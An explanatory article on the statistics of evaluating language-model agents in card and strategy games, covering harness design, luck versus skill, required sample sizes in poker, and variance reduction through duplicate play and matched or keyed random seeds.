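# Evaluating language-model agents in long games with hidden information and chance

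## How does a language model play a game through tool calls?

Game-based evaluation measures a language model by having it play games, against other models or against a fixed program, and recording the results. A language model reads and produces text, so developers connect it to the game with software called a harness. The harness describes the position in words, sends the description to the model and passes the model's answer to the game. The model answers with a tool call, which is a structured request that the game program can carry out, such as one to discard the seven of hearts. The model and harness together form the agent, so a win or loss is strictly the agent's result, not the model's alone.

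Researchers began testing models with games partly because fixed question sets become less useful over time. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Game Arena* that strong models already score near the maximum on older sets and that test questions can leak into training data, whereas game opponents get harder to beat as models improve. In *GAMEBENCH*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on nine lesser-known board, card and social deduction games and found that no tested model matched human play. Many benchmarks since then use games with hidden hands, shuffled decks and a result that comes only after many moves.

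### One turn of Coup

Saba Imran built a benchmark around Coup, a bluffing card game, and ran 53 games among six models from mid-2025. The deck has fifteen cards, three for each of five characters. Every player starts with two face-down cards and two coins. The stronger actions belong to characters. The Duke takes three coins (an action called Tax), the Captain steals two, and the Assassin pays three to make another player lose a card. Players may claim a character whether or not they hold it, and any other player may challenge the claim. A claimant who can't show the card loses a card. If the claimant does show it, the challenger loses a card, and the claimant shuffles the exposed card into the deck and draws a replacement. The last player with a card wins.

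Partway through one game, Imran's log prints the full state:

| Player | Model | Coins | Cards in hand | Cards lost, face up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | Captain, Assassin | none |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 2 | Captain | Ambassador |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 2 | Ambassador | Assassin |
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | Duke | Contessa |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | Captain, Ambassador | none |
| 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | Duke | Contessa |

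Only the game program has this table. (The log also gives the deck as two cards. Fifteen less the eight in hands and the four face up leaves three, so either the printout or the program has lost one, and nothing in the players' prompts would have revealed it.)

On Player 6's turn, the harness writes a prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro with everyone's coins, the number of cards each player holds, the lost cards, a log of public events, a reminder of the rules and the model's own card, but not the other players' hands. The model replies with a function call that selects Tax. The call's "reasoning" field holds a short justification, which in this case is that a player who really has the Duke can take the coins safely. Imran stores this text but shows it to no one, not even to the same model on later turns. In some games the call also has a field for a public remark to the table.

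The program then checks whether Coup's rules allow the requested move. For instance, a player with ten or more coins must spend seven on a "coup", which makes another player lose a card. (How to handle a call that fails this check is a separate problem.) Tax is legal here, but other players can challenge it, so the program prompts each of the other five models with that player's view of the game, and each decides whether to challenge. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash decline, while both Claude models challenge. The program randomly selects Claude Opus 4 from the two challengers, and Player 6 reveals the Duke.

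Under the rules, Player 6 collects three coins and exchanges the Duke for a new card, and Claude Opus 4 loses one of its two cards. Six models have made six decisions this turn, and Claude Opus 4 must make a seventh by choosing which card to give up. The program updates the state and the log, and the harness writes the view for the next player.

Other benchmarks divide the labour in much the same way and follow the same sequence of view, answer, check and update. In *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025), the game library OpenSpiel holds the state, checks each action and applies it, while the prompt lists the legal moves. GameLab's *Can frontier AI models actually play Gin Rummy?* tests models on gin rummy, in which players collect sets and runs of cards, and splits each turn into smaller requests. The model sees its hand, the point total of its unmatched cards,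 the top of the discard pile, the number of cards left in the stock, the size of the opponent's hand and the last three discards. It first asks to draw, from the stock or the discard pile. If its unmatched cards then total ten points or fewer, it may end the hand; otherwise it discards. GameLab's models write these requests as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, while Imran's use model providers' built-in function calling. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ask for a move in a prescribed format at the end of ordinary text.

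Tool calls can also fetch information. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) connected models to the strategy game Civilization VI through 76 tools, and the agent sees only the information it requests. The instructions recommended checking each side's progress towards victory every 20 turns. Agents checked every 30 to 75 turns, and in 8 of the 20 defeats that such a check could have detected, they made no checks in the last 20 turns. In this kind of game, an agent can therefore lack information either because the rules hide it or because the agent never requested it.

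### Hidden information, chance and delay

When Claude Opus 4 made its challenge, it could see six cards, its own two and the four lost ones. The other nine, including all three Dukes, were hidden, and Player 6 might have held any of the five characters. An information set is the set of all game states that a player cannot tell apart, given what they have seen. Here it contains every way the nine hidden cards could be distributed among the other players' hands and the deck. A strategy assigns a probability to each available action at every information set. A language-model agent's strategy is not written down, but it can be understood as how often the model would choose each move if it were sent the same view many times.

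We usually judge a choice like this challenge by its expected value, the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. If Player 6's card were a random draw from the nine, it would be a Duke one time in three. Player 6 would therefore lose a card with probability 2/3, and the challenger would lose one with probability 1/3. Counting crudely in cards, the challenger's expected gain would be 1/3 of a card.

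But Player 6 chose to claim the Duke, and the choice is evidence. Suppose this player always takes Tax with a Duke in hand, and takes it with probability *b* without one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

P(Duke | claim) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 2*b*/3) = 1 / (1 + 2*b*).

Against a player who always bluffs (*b* = 1), the chance stays at 1/3. If Player 6 bluffs half the time, the chance is 1/2 and the challenge has an expected value of zero. If Player 6 bluffs one time in four, the chance is 2/3 and the challenge has an expected loss of 1/3 of a card. Whether the same call from the same view is right can therefore depend on the opponent.

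The models' own reasons were weaker than this. Claude Opus 4 wrote that Players 1 and 4 had already proved they held Dukes, which made a third in Player 6's hand unlikely. It left out that a proven Duke goes back into the deck. GPT-5 mini put the chance of a Duke at about 27%, but declined to challenge because it mistook the remaining 73%, its chance of winning the challenge, for its risk of losing.

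A chance event is any step decided by a random draw, such as the opening deal or the replacement for the exposed Duke. Imran's program adds one that doesn't come from the cards. When two players both choose to challenge, the program picks one of them at random. If it had picked Claude Sonnet 4, that model would have lost the card. Imran acknowledges that this discards the other challenger's success or failure, but assumes the effect becomes trivial over enough games.

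Computers produce such draws with a random number generator, and a number called the seed determines the generator's output. GameLab's sample configuration lists seeds 201 to 225, one per match, and a program that starts again from seed 201 deals the same shuffle. Chance therefore overlaps a little with hidden information. If the program shuffles the whole deck at the start, the next card is already determined, but no player knows it. For the player, this is no different from a card drawn at random during the game.

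Over whole games, though, hidden information and chance don't always occur together. Backgammon has dice but no hidden information. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes the opposite case, a game in which each player secretly decides which piece is royal and can move that status to another piece during play. The hidden information comes from an opponent's choice, not from a deal. Poker has both hidden information and chance, and chess has neither.

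Delayed results are a separate difficulty from hidden information and chance, and chess has them too. Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, counted the steps in eight card games. Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with six cards, and riichi mahjong, which runs over several rounds, both have hidden information and chance, but Leduc hold'em averaged 3.6 steps per game and riichi mahjong averaged 657. *SAGA* (2026) describes Civilization-style play as offering no feedback except a final score. Hidden information makes decisions harder, and chance adds noise to the result however good the decisions are. Delay spreads a single result over hundreds of decisions, so a loss does not by itself identify the move that caused it.

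### Many separate hands or one long run

The games in current use vary a good deal in length and in what they conceal:

- *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) uses small games (Kuhn and Leduc poker, Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, Dark Hex) against named opponents, one of which always bets.
- Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, set models against a single very strong program at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the standard form of poker in computer research.
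- *Poker Arena* (2026) ran seven models through 50 hold'em tournaments, 1,000 hands in all.
- Wang and colleagues cover gin rummy, Uno, mahjong, three forms of poker and two Chinese card games, DouDizhu and Guandan, in which some players form teams.
- Game Arena includes Werewolf, where eight players talk and vote, and two of them secretly work against the rest.
- *MINDGAMES* (2026) combines several games that call for guessing what others believe, modelling opponents and cooperating.
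- BalatroBench uses Balatro, a solitary deck-building game based on poker hands, and ranks models by the average round they reach.
- Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, use Slay the Spire 2, in which the player builds a deck while fighting through a series of random encounters.
- CivBench has one agent run a civilization against the game's built-in opponents.

An episode is one complete unit of play that ends in a result, and the evaluations in this list define it differently. Provost and colleagues treat every poker hand as independent. Both players' chips return to the same starting amount before each deal, so losses in an unlucky hand don't affect later hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also reset the chips, but they group hands into episodes of 100. The prompt contains the full text of all earlier hands in the episode, including both players' private cards, which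 are revealed after each hand, so knowledge of the opponent carries over. In GameLab's gin rummy, the score carries over as well, because the players keep dealing new hands until one of them reaches 100 points.

In Slay the Spire 2, health and deck carry over from one fight to the next, so a bad draw in an early battle leaves the agent weaker in every later one, and a card it picks up may shape its play for the rest of the run. Cheng and colleagues report a median of 67 strategic model calls per run, plus roughly 500 smaller decisions that simple rules or a faster model handle. One episode of Civilization VI can exceed 300 turns and take thousands of tool calls, and where an agent founds its first cities limits what it can do much later. In games like these, luck affects both the score and which decisions the agent will face.

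### The quantity an evaluation estimates

In all of these games the evaluator is after the same kind of number, the expected result of a fixed agent against stated opponents under stated rules. Write *z* for one complete course of play, from the first deal to the end, and *u*(*z*) for the agent's result in it. Then the quantity is

V = Σ *c*(*z*) · *a*(*z*) · *o*(*z*) · *u*(*z*),

where the sum runs over every possible course of play. The factor *c*(*z*) is the probability of the chance events along the way, *a*(*z*) the probability that the agent makes its moves in *z* when it gets the chance, and *o*(*z*) the same for the opponents. For any game of interest the sum has far too many terms to compute. Evaluators play a number of episodes and take the average, which approaches V as the episodes accumulate, though how quickly depends on the variance, the spread of single results around their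 mean.

V is defined only once each factor is specified. The agent includes the harness, so changing the prompt or the memory makes a new agent, even with the same model. The evaluator also chooses how to measure the result *u*. Coup has one winner, but Imran also measures how long each model lasts before elimination, which gives credit for second place. Cheng and colleagues score a victory as 100 and a defeat as the floor reached plus 17⅓ points for each major opponent beaten. An agent that survives long but seldom wins would look better on either measure than on wins alone.

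The opponents and the rules matter at least as much. Poker researchers express results in bb/100, the number of big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) that a player wins or loses per hundred hands. Grok 4 lost about 60 bb/100 against Provost and colleagues' program but won about 27 bb/100 against nine other language models in Game Arena. Game Arena also used stacks half as deep and gave the model a record of earlier hands, so the two figures estimate different quantities and don't contradict each other.

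## Why does the final result say so little about skill?

The average of finished games approaches V slowly, and it can have the wrong sign before it gets close. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against a program that had beaten Slumbot, previously the strongest poker program open to the public, by 19 bb/100. In raw chips, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting won 29 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.6 won 21. AIVAT, a correction for luck, turned these wins into losses of about 18 and 20 bb/100. GPT-5.3 at its highest setting was the best model after the correction but only sixth by raw chips.

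### Where the noise comes from

Much of the noise comes from the agent's own cards. A pair of aces usually wins chips and a seven with a two usually doesn't, whoever is playing them. The opponent's hidden cards add more noise. An agent with two kings is in the same information set whether the opponent holds queens or aces, so it has to play both cases the same way, even though the results are very different.

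Strong opponents also randomise their moves. A player who bets large only with strong hands reveals those hands, so good poker requires occasional bluffs, and whether a bluff is well timed is partly luck. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a poker program that played 33 professionals, gives weaker cards and badly timed bluffs as reasons why the better player may lose a short match.

The agent also adds randomness. A language model normally picks each word by sampling from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely word. The same prompt can therefore lead the agent to call in one run and fold in the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for the statistical analysis of model tests, warns that one model's scores can differ between two runs of a test by more than the published gap between two models.

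Let D stand for all the draws in an episode and U for the result. The variance of the result then splits into two parts:

Var(U) = Var(E[U | D]) + E[Var(U | D)].

The first part, A, measures how much the average result changes from one deal to another. The second, B, measures how much the result varies when the same players replay the same deal. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) similarly separates variation due to which questions a test contains from variation that remains once the questions are fixed. If an evaluator plays *n* different deals *k* times each, the variance of the average is A/*n* + B/(*nk*). Replays reduce only the second term, so an evaluator who replays a handful of deals hundreds of times gets a precise average for those deals but still a poor estimate of how the players would do across the whole game.

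### Sound decisions that lose

Suppose a poker pot holds 10 big blinds and the opponent bets 5 more on the last round. The agent's hand beats only a bluff, and this opponent bluffs here one time in three. Calling wins 15 big blinds against a bluff and loses 5 otherwise, so its expected value is

(1/3)(15) − (2/3)(5) = 1.67 big blinds,

while folding has a value of zero. Calling is right, and it loses two times out of three.

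The standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing in results, is 9.4 big blinds for this one call. An evaluator would need to see the same call about 120 times to be confident from the results alone that it makes money, and in a real match the exact situation may never come up again.

A match total is harder still to interpret, because it adds up many such decisions. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle run Game Arena, where a 100-hand poker match takes about 258 model calls per side. A loss of 40 big blinds in one match could equally come from flawless play with bad cards or from good play with one terrible decision. Playing more matches makes the average more precise, but it doesn't show how much each decision contributed.

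### How quickly an edge emerges

Poker with stacks that reset after every hand is the simplest case. Write δ for the agent's edge, its expected profit per hand, and σ for the standard deviation of a single hand. After *n* independent hands:

- the expected total is *n*δ;
- the standard deviation of the total is σ√*n*;
- the standard error of the average, its typical distance from the true value, is σ/√*n*.

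The edge grows in proportion to *n* and the noise only in proportion to √*n*, so the edge eventually exceeds the noise. How large *n* must be depends on σ. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) had a poker program play a million hands against itself with stacks of 100 big blinds. The standard deviation was 25.962 chips a hand, or about 13 big blinds of 2 chips each.

Provost and colleagues put the win rate of a strong professional at around 5 bb/100, which is δ = 0.05 big blinds a hand. An agent with that edge would fare as follows:

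| Hands | Expected lead (big blinds) | Standard deviation (big blinds) | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 130 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 410 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,300 | 65% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,100 | 89% |
| 260,000 | 13,000 | 6,600 | 97.5% |

The result of a single 100-hand match is close to a coin toss. Even after 10,000 hands, an agent with a professional's edge still has about a one-in-three chance of being behind.

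To decide whether a lead could be luck, statisticians divide it by its standard error. The ratio is called *z*, and by convention a result is significant at the 95% level if *z* is at least 1.96 in either direction, which luck alone would produce one time in twenty. Setting δ√*n*/σ equal to 1.96 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 σ/δ)² = (1.96 × 12.98/0.05)² ≈ 260,000 hands.

Even 260,000 hands would often be too few. An agent whose true edge is exactly 5 bb/100 has an *expected* z of 1.96 after that many hands, so about half of such experiments would give a z below 1.96. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends planning for power, the probability that an experiment detects a real difference. For 80% power, 1.96 + 0.84 replaces 1.96 in the formula, and the requirement rises to about 530,000 hands. Showing that one model does 5 bb/100 better than another against the same program doubles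 the number of hands each model needs, because both results are noisy.

Small flaws are practically invisible at this scale. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 got its own cards wrong in about 2% of hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. If it lost one big blind per slip on average (a made-up figure), it would lose 2 bb/100, and detecting that loss from raw results would take about 1.6 million hands. The researchers noticed the slips by reading the model's stated reasoning.

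These calculations assume that hands are independent and that totals roughly follow a normal distribution. Hands are not independent if an agent remembers earlier ones and changes its play, as it can in Game Arena. The normal approximation is good for many thousands of hands but rougher for 100, where one all-in pot can outweigh all the other hands. The figure of 13 big blinds is also specific to one program and stack size. The spread would be smaller for a cautious agent and is usually larger with deeper stacks.

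Still, the formula gives a fair idea of what to expect. After 5,000 hands the standard error is about 18 bb/100, and Provost and colleagues used stacks twice as deep, which helps to explain how a losing model could finish 29 bb/100 ahead. Burch and colleagues' million-hand match between two copies of a program is another useful check. Neither side had an edge, but one finished about 1.9 bb/100 ahead.

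### The Claudico match

Researchers met this problem well before language models played poker. In April and May 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four leading professionals, 20,000 hands with each. Ganzfried (2015), one of the program's three creators, describes the match in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*. The humans won by 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands, which is nearly double a strong professional's usual margin. Although the organisers dealt each set of cards twice, with the sides exchanged, to reduce luck, the result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

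The formula would have predicted a borderline result. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds a hand, the standard error after 80,000 hands is 4.6 bb/100 and *z* is almost exactly 2. Claudico's stacks were 200 big blinds deep, so the true standard deviation may well have been larger, though the exchanged cards would have reduced it.

The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called this a "statistical tie". That seems too generous to the program, because failing to rule out a true difference of zero is not evidence that the difference is zero. The best single estimate was still that the humans were better by 9 bb/100, and the data fitted an advantage of 18 bb/100 about as well as no advantage.

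The individual results were even less informative. Spice and Watts report chip counts that work out to wins of about 26 bb/100 for Bjorn Li, 11 for Doug Polk and 4 for Dong Kim, and a loss of 4 for Jason Les. In a list published before the match, Polk had ranked himself first and Li third. Each result is based on 20,000 hands and has a standard error of about 9 bb/100. If all four players had been equally good, a gap this wide between the best and worst results would still occur a little less than one time in ten.

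A hand from Ganzfried's account also shows how little we can learn about particular decisions from the total. Claudico had strategies for only a limited number of bet sizes, so it matched each opposing bet to a nearby size, partly at random. In this hand it treated a raise as a call, which had a probability of around 3%. It then misjudged the pot and folded a strong hand after putting in about 15,000 chips, or roughly three-quarters of its stack. This one unlucky draw inside the program accounted for about 2% of the final margin.

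In the other episode, the team removed very large bets from Claudico's options partway through the match because it was bluffing with the wrong hands. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the players' own analysis, Claudico had been making money on those bets. This result conflicted with the theoretical objection to the bets, and the match was far too short to show whether they were profitable in the long run.

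A successor, Libratus, later beat four professionals by 1,766,250 chips over 120,000 hands, or 14.7 bb/100 with the same blinds. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that the victory was statistically significant. The larger margin raised *z* by 60%, compared with only 22% for the extra hands. Still, *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) notes that the variance was too high for any statistical comparison of the individual human players.

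### Counting wins instead of margins

Many benchmarks discard some of their evidence. Plomecka and colleagues reduce each episode to a win, draw or loss so that ten games with incompatible scores can share one leaderboard. A poker match won by one chip then counts the same as one won by 5,000 chips.

If an agent with an edge of 20 big blinds per 100 hands plays 200 matches of 100 hands, its expected lead in total chips is 4,000 big blinds with a standard deviation of about 1,840, so *z* is about 2.2. In a single match, its expected lead is 20 big blinds with a standard deviation of 130, so it wins about 56% of matches, or 112 out of 200. Two equal players would average 100 wins each with a standard deviation of 7.1, so *z* for match wins is about 1.7. The same 20,000 hands would typically give a significant result by chips but not by wins.

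The general rule follows from the shape of the bell curve. Let *d* be the edge per match divided by the standard deviation of one match. When *d* is small, the chance of winning is about 1/2 + *d*/√(2π). Each win or loss has a standard deviation of about 1/2, so over *m* matches

*z* by margins = *d*√*m*, and *z* by wins ≈ *d*√*m* × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 *d*√*m*.

To make up for the factor of 0.80, an evaluator who counts wins needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many matches.

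*Poker Arena* had seven models play 50 sessions at one table. Kimi K2 lost an average of 251 chips per session, with a standard error of about 59, which puts it 4.2 standard errors below breaking even. It finished first in 3 sessions, compared with an equal share of 7.1, but that shortfall is only 1.7 standard deviations. The order in the middle also changes with the measure, as Qwen3-max was sixth by chips but fourth by first places. Neither order means much there, because *Poker Arena* found that the middle four were statistically tied even by chips.

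If a few very large pots dominate the totals, the normal approximation becomes inaccurate and a count of wins can be a steadier measure than margins. The two can also measure different things, since an agent that often wins a little and occasionally loses a lot may have a good match record and a negative V.

*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports a card-game tournament among 50 agents in which each pair played a match of 500 games. Ranking the agents by matches won instead of single games moved 23 of them by two or more places. The agent rated first from single games came eighth by matches because it lost 11 of its 49. In a separate playoff with 2,000 games per pair, the same agent won an average of 65% of games in the matches it won and 46% in those it lost. The standard error was only about one percentage point per match, so noise can't explain much of the difference. The agent beat some opponents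 heavily and lost narrowly to others, and those margins affect its rating from single games but not its count of matches won.

### When early luck compounds

The square-root rule depends on each hand starting afresh. Early luck carries over in Civilization VI and Slay the Spire 2, and it can also grow. A simple model shows what this does to the evidence. Let L be the agent's lead after turn *t*, and suppose that any existing lead is multiplied by *b* each turn, while skill adds δ and luck adds a random amount ε with standard deviation σ:

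L(*t*) = *b* L(*t* − 1) + δ + ε(*t*).

With *b* = 1 this is the poker case, in which the expected lead divided by its standard deviation is (δ/σ)√*t* and grows without limit. With *b* above 1, both the expected lead and the luck grow exponentially, and the ratio levels off at

(δ/σ) √((*b* + 1)/(*b* − 1)).

Suppose, for illustration, that a lead grows by 5% a turn. The final lead then contains no more evidence of skill than 41 separate turns would, however long the game runs. About 86% of the luck in the final lead comes from the first 20 turns. Turns 100 to 300 cost the evaluator just as much to play but add almost no evidence of skill to the final lead.

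The model simplifies real games, where growth slows down, opponents gang up on a leader, and a late blunder can still lose a won position. Skill may also matter most in the early turns, in which case they should have a large effect on the result. But the model does explain why one 300-turn game provides less evidence of skill than 300 hands of poker. To get more evidence, the evaluator has to run another game from the beginning.

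### What a late result costs

In Game Arena, a poker episode gives a single win or loss after 100 hands and about 515 model calls, counting both sides. Each episode costs an average of $35.51 over the full planned schedule, in which every pair of models plays 200 episodes. (Plomecka and colleagues stop early when they are confident which model is better, and the episodes they actually played cost about $34.82 each.) Chess takes 42 calls per side and costs about $8 an episode, while a bargaining game takes 4 and costs about 56 cents. Poker made up 20% of all episodes in the ten-game suite but 72.5% of the spending, $1.04 million out of $1.44 million.

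Running 200 episodes for one pair of models costs about $7,100. With 13 big blinds a hand and no control for the cards, that is enough to confirm an edge of roughly 18 bb/100 from chips, or 23 from match wins. Confirming a professional's edge of 5 bb/100 would take about 2,600 episodes and $92,000 by chips, or about 4,100 episodes and $145,000 by wins. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that they set their episode targets for operational reasons, not from a statistical calculation. These figures understate how much their leaderboard can learn from the data, because it combines each model's results against many opponents.

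In one pairing, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 118 matches to 82, which gives a *z* of about 2.5 if the matches were independent. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore very probably the better player, but the size of its edge is uncertain. Converted back into chips under the same assumptions, the 95% range for that edge is about 7 to 53 bb/100.

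## What do matched seeds and swapped seats achieve?

An evaluator can make a comparison less noisy without running more episodes by giving both agents the same cards. If two agents each play 1,000 hands against the same program and one receives more aces, part of the gap between their scores comes from the deal. If both play the same 1,000 deals, much of that effect cancels out. Statisticians call this technique common random numbers. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, trace it to computer simulations of the 1950s.

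### The variance of a difference

Let X be one agent's result on a deal and Y the other's, with averages μ and ν. The variance of the gap between them is

Var(X − Y) = E[((X − μ) − (Y − ν))²] = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of (X − μ)(Y − ν). It is positive if both agents tend to do better than usual on the same deals. If the agents play different deals, their results are independent and the covariance is zero. Matching the deals reduces the noise when the covariance is positive, and it doesn't bias the estimate because the average of X − Y is the same either way.

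Suppose both variances equal σ², and write *r* for the correlation, which is then the covariance divided by σ². The formula becomes 2σ²(1 − *r*), compared with 2σ² for unmatched deals, so the number of matches an evaluator needs shrinks by the factor 1 − *r*. In poker with a standard deviation of 13 big blinds a hand, showing at the 95% level that one agent does 5 bb/100 better than another against the same program takes:

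| Correlation *r* | Hands per agent |
|---|---|
| 0 (unmatched) | 520,000 |
| 0.3 | 360,000 |
| 0.5 | 260,000 |
| 0.9 | 52,000 |

Two agents on the same deal share the luck of the deal (A in the earlier split of the variance) but not the luck that varies between replays (B). If both agents have the same A and the same B, the correlation *r* can be at most A/(A + B), and it reaches that value only if each deal helps or hurts both agents equally.

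In practice, *r* depends heavily on what is being compared. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compares an economic simulation with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the simulated government aimed at both growth and equality, the matched 95% confidence interval for the effect on wealth inequality was about a fifth as wide as the unmatched one, and only the matched interval excluded zero.

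Sharma also warns that matching makes the comparison less precise than separate seeds would if the correlation is negative. This could happen in a trading game where a random price rise helps an agent that mostly buys and hurts one that mostly sells, because the shared draws would push the two agents' scores in opposite directions on every seed.

### Duplicate bridge and duplicate poker

Card players have long used the same idea in duplicate bridge. In a match between two teams of four, each team sends one pair to each of two tables. Both tables play the same deals, but the team that holds the north–south cards at one table holds the east–west cards at the other. The score depends on the difference between the two results, so a team gains nothing from strong cards alone.

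Two poker agents can do this at a single table by playing each deal twice and swapping seats and cards in between. Let X be what agent 1 wins with one of the two hands, and Y what agent 2 wins with the same hand after the swap. Agent 1 loses whatever agent 2 wins, so agent 1's total over the two games is X − Y and the same variance formula applies. If agent 1 wins 40 big blinds with aces against kings, and agent 2 then wins only 25 with the aces, agent 1 finishes 15 big blinds ahead even though both agents held the aces once.

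In Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues shuffle the decks for 100 hands in advance and have two models play the whole sequence twice, so the 20,000 hands for each pair of models come from 10,000 deals. The researchers describe this method, called duplicate play, as standard in computer poker tournaments, but they know of no earlier language-model benchmark that used it.

Mirrored matches make the ratings in Game Arena modestly more precise. Plomecka and colleagues recalculated the uncertainty in their ratings with the two halves of each mirrored match grouped together, and the intervals shrank to 0.900 of their former width in poker and 0.883 in bargaining. Squaring these figures gives variance ratios of 0.81 and 0.78, so *r* is only about 0.2 for the win-or-loss result of an episode. At that ratio, 200 mirrored poker episodes give about as much precision as 247 unmatched ones. Mirroring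 adds no cost and saves the nearly $1,700 that the extra 47 episodes would have cost for each pair of models.

The gain is small partly because these results are wins and losses, not margins. If chip totals follow a normal distribution and the players are about equal, a correlation of 0.19 between wins corresponds to one of about 0.3 between chip totals. Even a correlation of 0.3 leaves most of the variance in place. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that AIVAT, the luck correction, reduces variance about thirtyfold compared with raw duplicate results. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which extends that correction, lists duplicate designs among the older ways to reduce noise in poker.

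Duplicate play also cancels less luck at a larger table. OS Poker, an environment built by the AI company Softmax, plays each shuffled deck twice and rotates the players by half the table between rounds. Two players swap hands completely, but at a table of six, each player swaps only with the player directly opposite. If the hands in seats 1 and 4 are both strong, the two players who share them do well in both rounds, and the other four never hold those cards. Softmax says the luck of the deal cancels within each pair of rounds, but this is true only between opposite seats. Giving every player every hand would take six rounds, and the order of play relative to particular opponents could still matter.

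### Why matching weakens during a game

A matched seed guarantees only that two games start alike. If one agent calls with a pair of eights and another folds them, they face different decisions from then on, even though the remaining cards are identical. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note that the games diverge further over a 100-hand episode because the models also build different histories of their opponents. By hand 80, two agents with the same cards may have different reasons to bluff.

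A worse problem arises when the agents' actions use up random numbers, because many game programs draw every number from a single stream. Klein and colleagues explain that in epidemic simulations, once one run uses a number that the other doesn't, all later numbers can serve different purposes in the two runs. In Coup, for instance, the reshuffle after a failed challenge would use extra numbers, so every later shuffle would use different numbers from those in a game with the same seed but no challenge.

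In a made-up fight in a deck-building game, agent 1 attacks a random enemy while agent 2 defends. The program turns each random number from 1 to 100 into an event.

| Event | One stream, agent 1 | One stream, agent 2 | Keyed streams, agent 1 | Keyed streams, agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards drawn on turn 1 | 12 | 12 | 34 | 34 |
| Target of the attack | 87 | – | 71 | – |
| Cards drawn on turn 2 | 45 | 87 | 58 | 58 |
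| Reward after the fight | 63 | 45 | 9 | 9 |

With one stream of random numbers, agent 2 draws its turn-2 cards with the number that agent 1 used for its target, and nothing matches afterwards. With keyed streams, the program calculates each number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "turn 2, cards drawn", so agent 1's extra draw doesn't affect any other event.

Klein and colleagues build their streams this way. Their program converts the name of each decision into a number, adds it to the seed and moves the stream forward by an amount that depends only on the time step. Each simulated person also has a fixed slot in the list of draws, so a birth in one run doesn't change the draws everyone else gets. For some applications, this reduced the number of simulations needed by more than a factor of ten. The reduction is probably smaller for games, because agents that play differently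 will still reach different positions.

A pre-shuffled deck achieves the same thing in games where all the luck comes from one deck and the players' choices don't affect who gets the next card. Two-player poker is such a game, because betting can end a hand early but can't change the next shared card. In gin rummy, the players' choices do affect who gets each card. If a player takes the top discard instead of drawing from the stock, the opponent gets the card that player would have drawn, and every later draw switches players too. An evaluator could avoid most of this by splitting the shuffled stock into two piles, one per player. Every unseen card is equally likely to be in either pile, so the odds are unchanged as long as neither pile runs out.

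Reshuffles need more care, since two agents may by then have different cards to shuffle. One solution is to give each card a random number determined by the card and the reshuffle, then sort the pile by those numbers. Two piles that share most of their cards will then come out in nearly the same order.

GameLab's gin rummy protocol partly achieves the keyed design. For every pairing, it plays a second set of games with the same hands and stock piles but the models' places swapped. Each seed, from 201 to 225, fixes one "match", which appears to mean a single hand, because GameLab describes an episode as containing several matches. If so, the third hand starts from the same shuffle in both games, however long the first two took. Within a hand, a given card can still be drawn by a different player, and one game may need more hands than the other, leaving the extra hands with no counterpart.

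GameLab treats it as a stronger sign that a model is the better player when it wins both games of a pair. That is reasonable, but one double win is still weak evidence, because one of two equal players would win both games half the time if the deal had no influence, and less often if it did. Showing that one model is better therefore takes many such pairs.

### The randomness that remains

Even when the cards match exactly, a model can play differently because its outputs are sampled. This variation is part of B, so matching the deals can't reduce it. It is present in all of GameLab's tests, which run every model at temperature 1.0.

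At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely word, but its output can still differ between runs. Companies process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect how the chips round intermediate results. When two words are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word. Requests may also go to servers with different hardware or software. A single changed word often does no harm, but if it turns a fold into a call, the rest of the hand is different.

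The opponent's bluffs vary too, so two agents can play a hand identically and still face different bets. The evaluator can use a keyed seed to fix the random choices of an opponent that is a program, but usually can't do so for a commercial language model.

*LocusRL* (2026) controls all three sources in a test of two versions of a trained model. Each version plays 60 games of Leduc hold'em against an opponent that moves at random. For both versions, game *j* uses the same three seeds, one for the cards, one for the opponent and one for the model's sampling. The experimenters can do this because they run the models themselves. The third seed gives only partial control, because two versions that assign different probabilities to their moves can turn the same random number into different actions.

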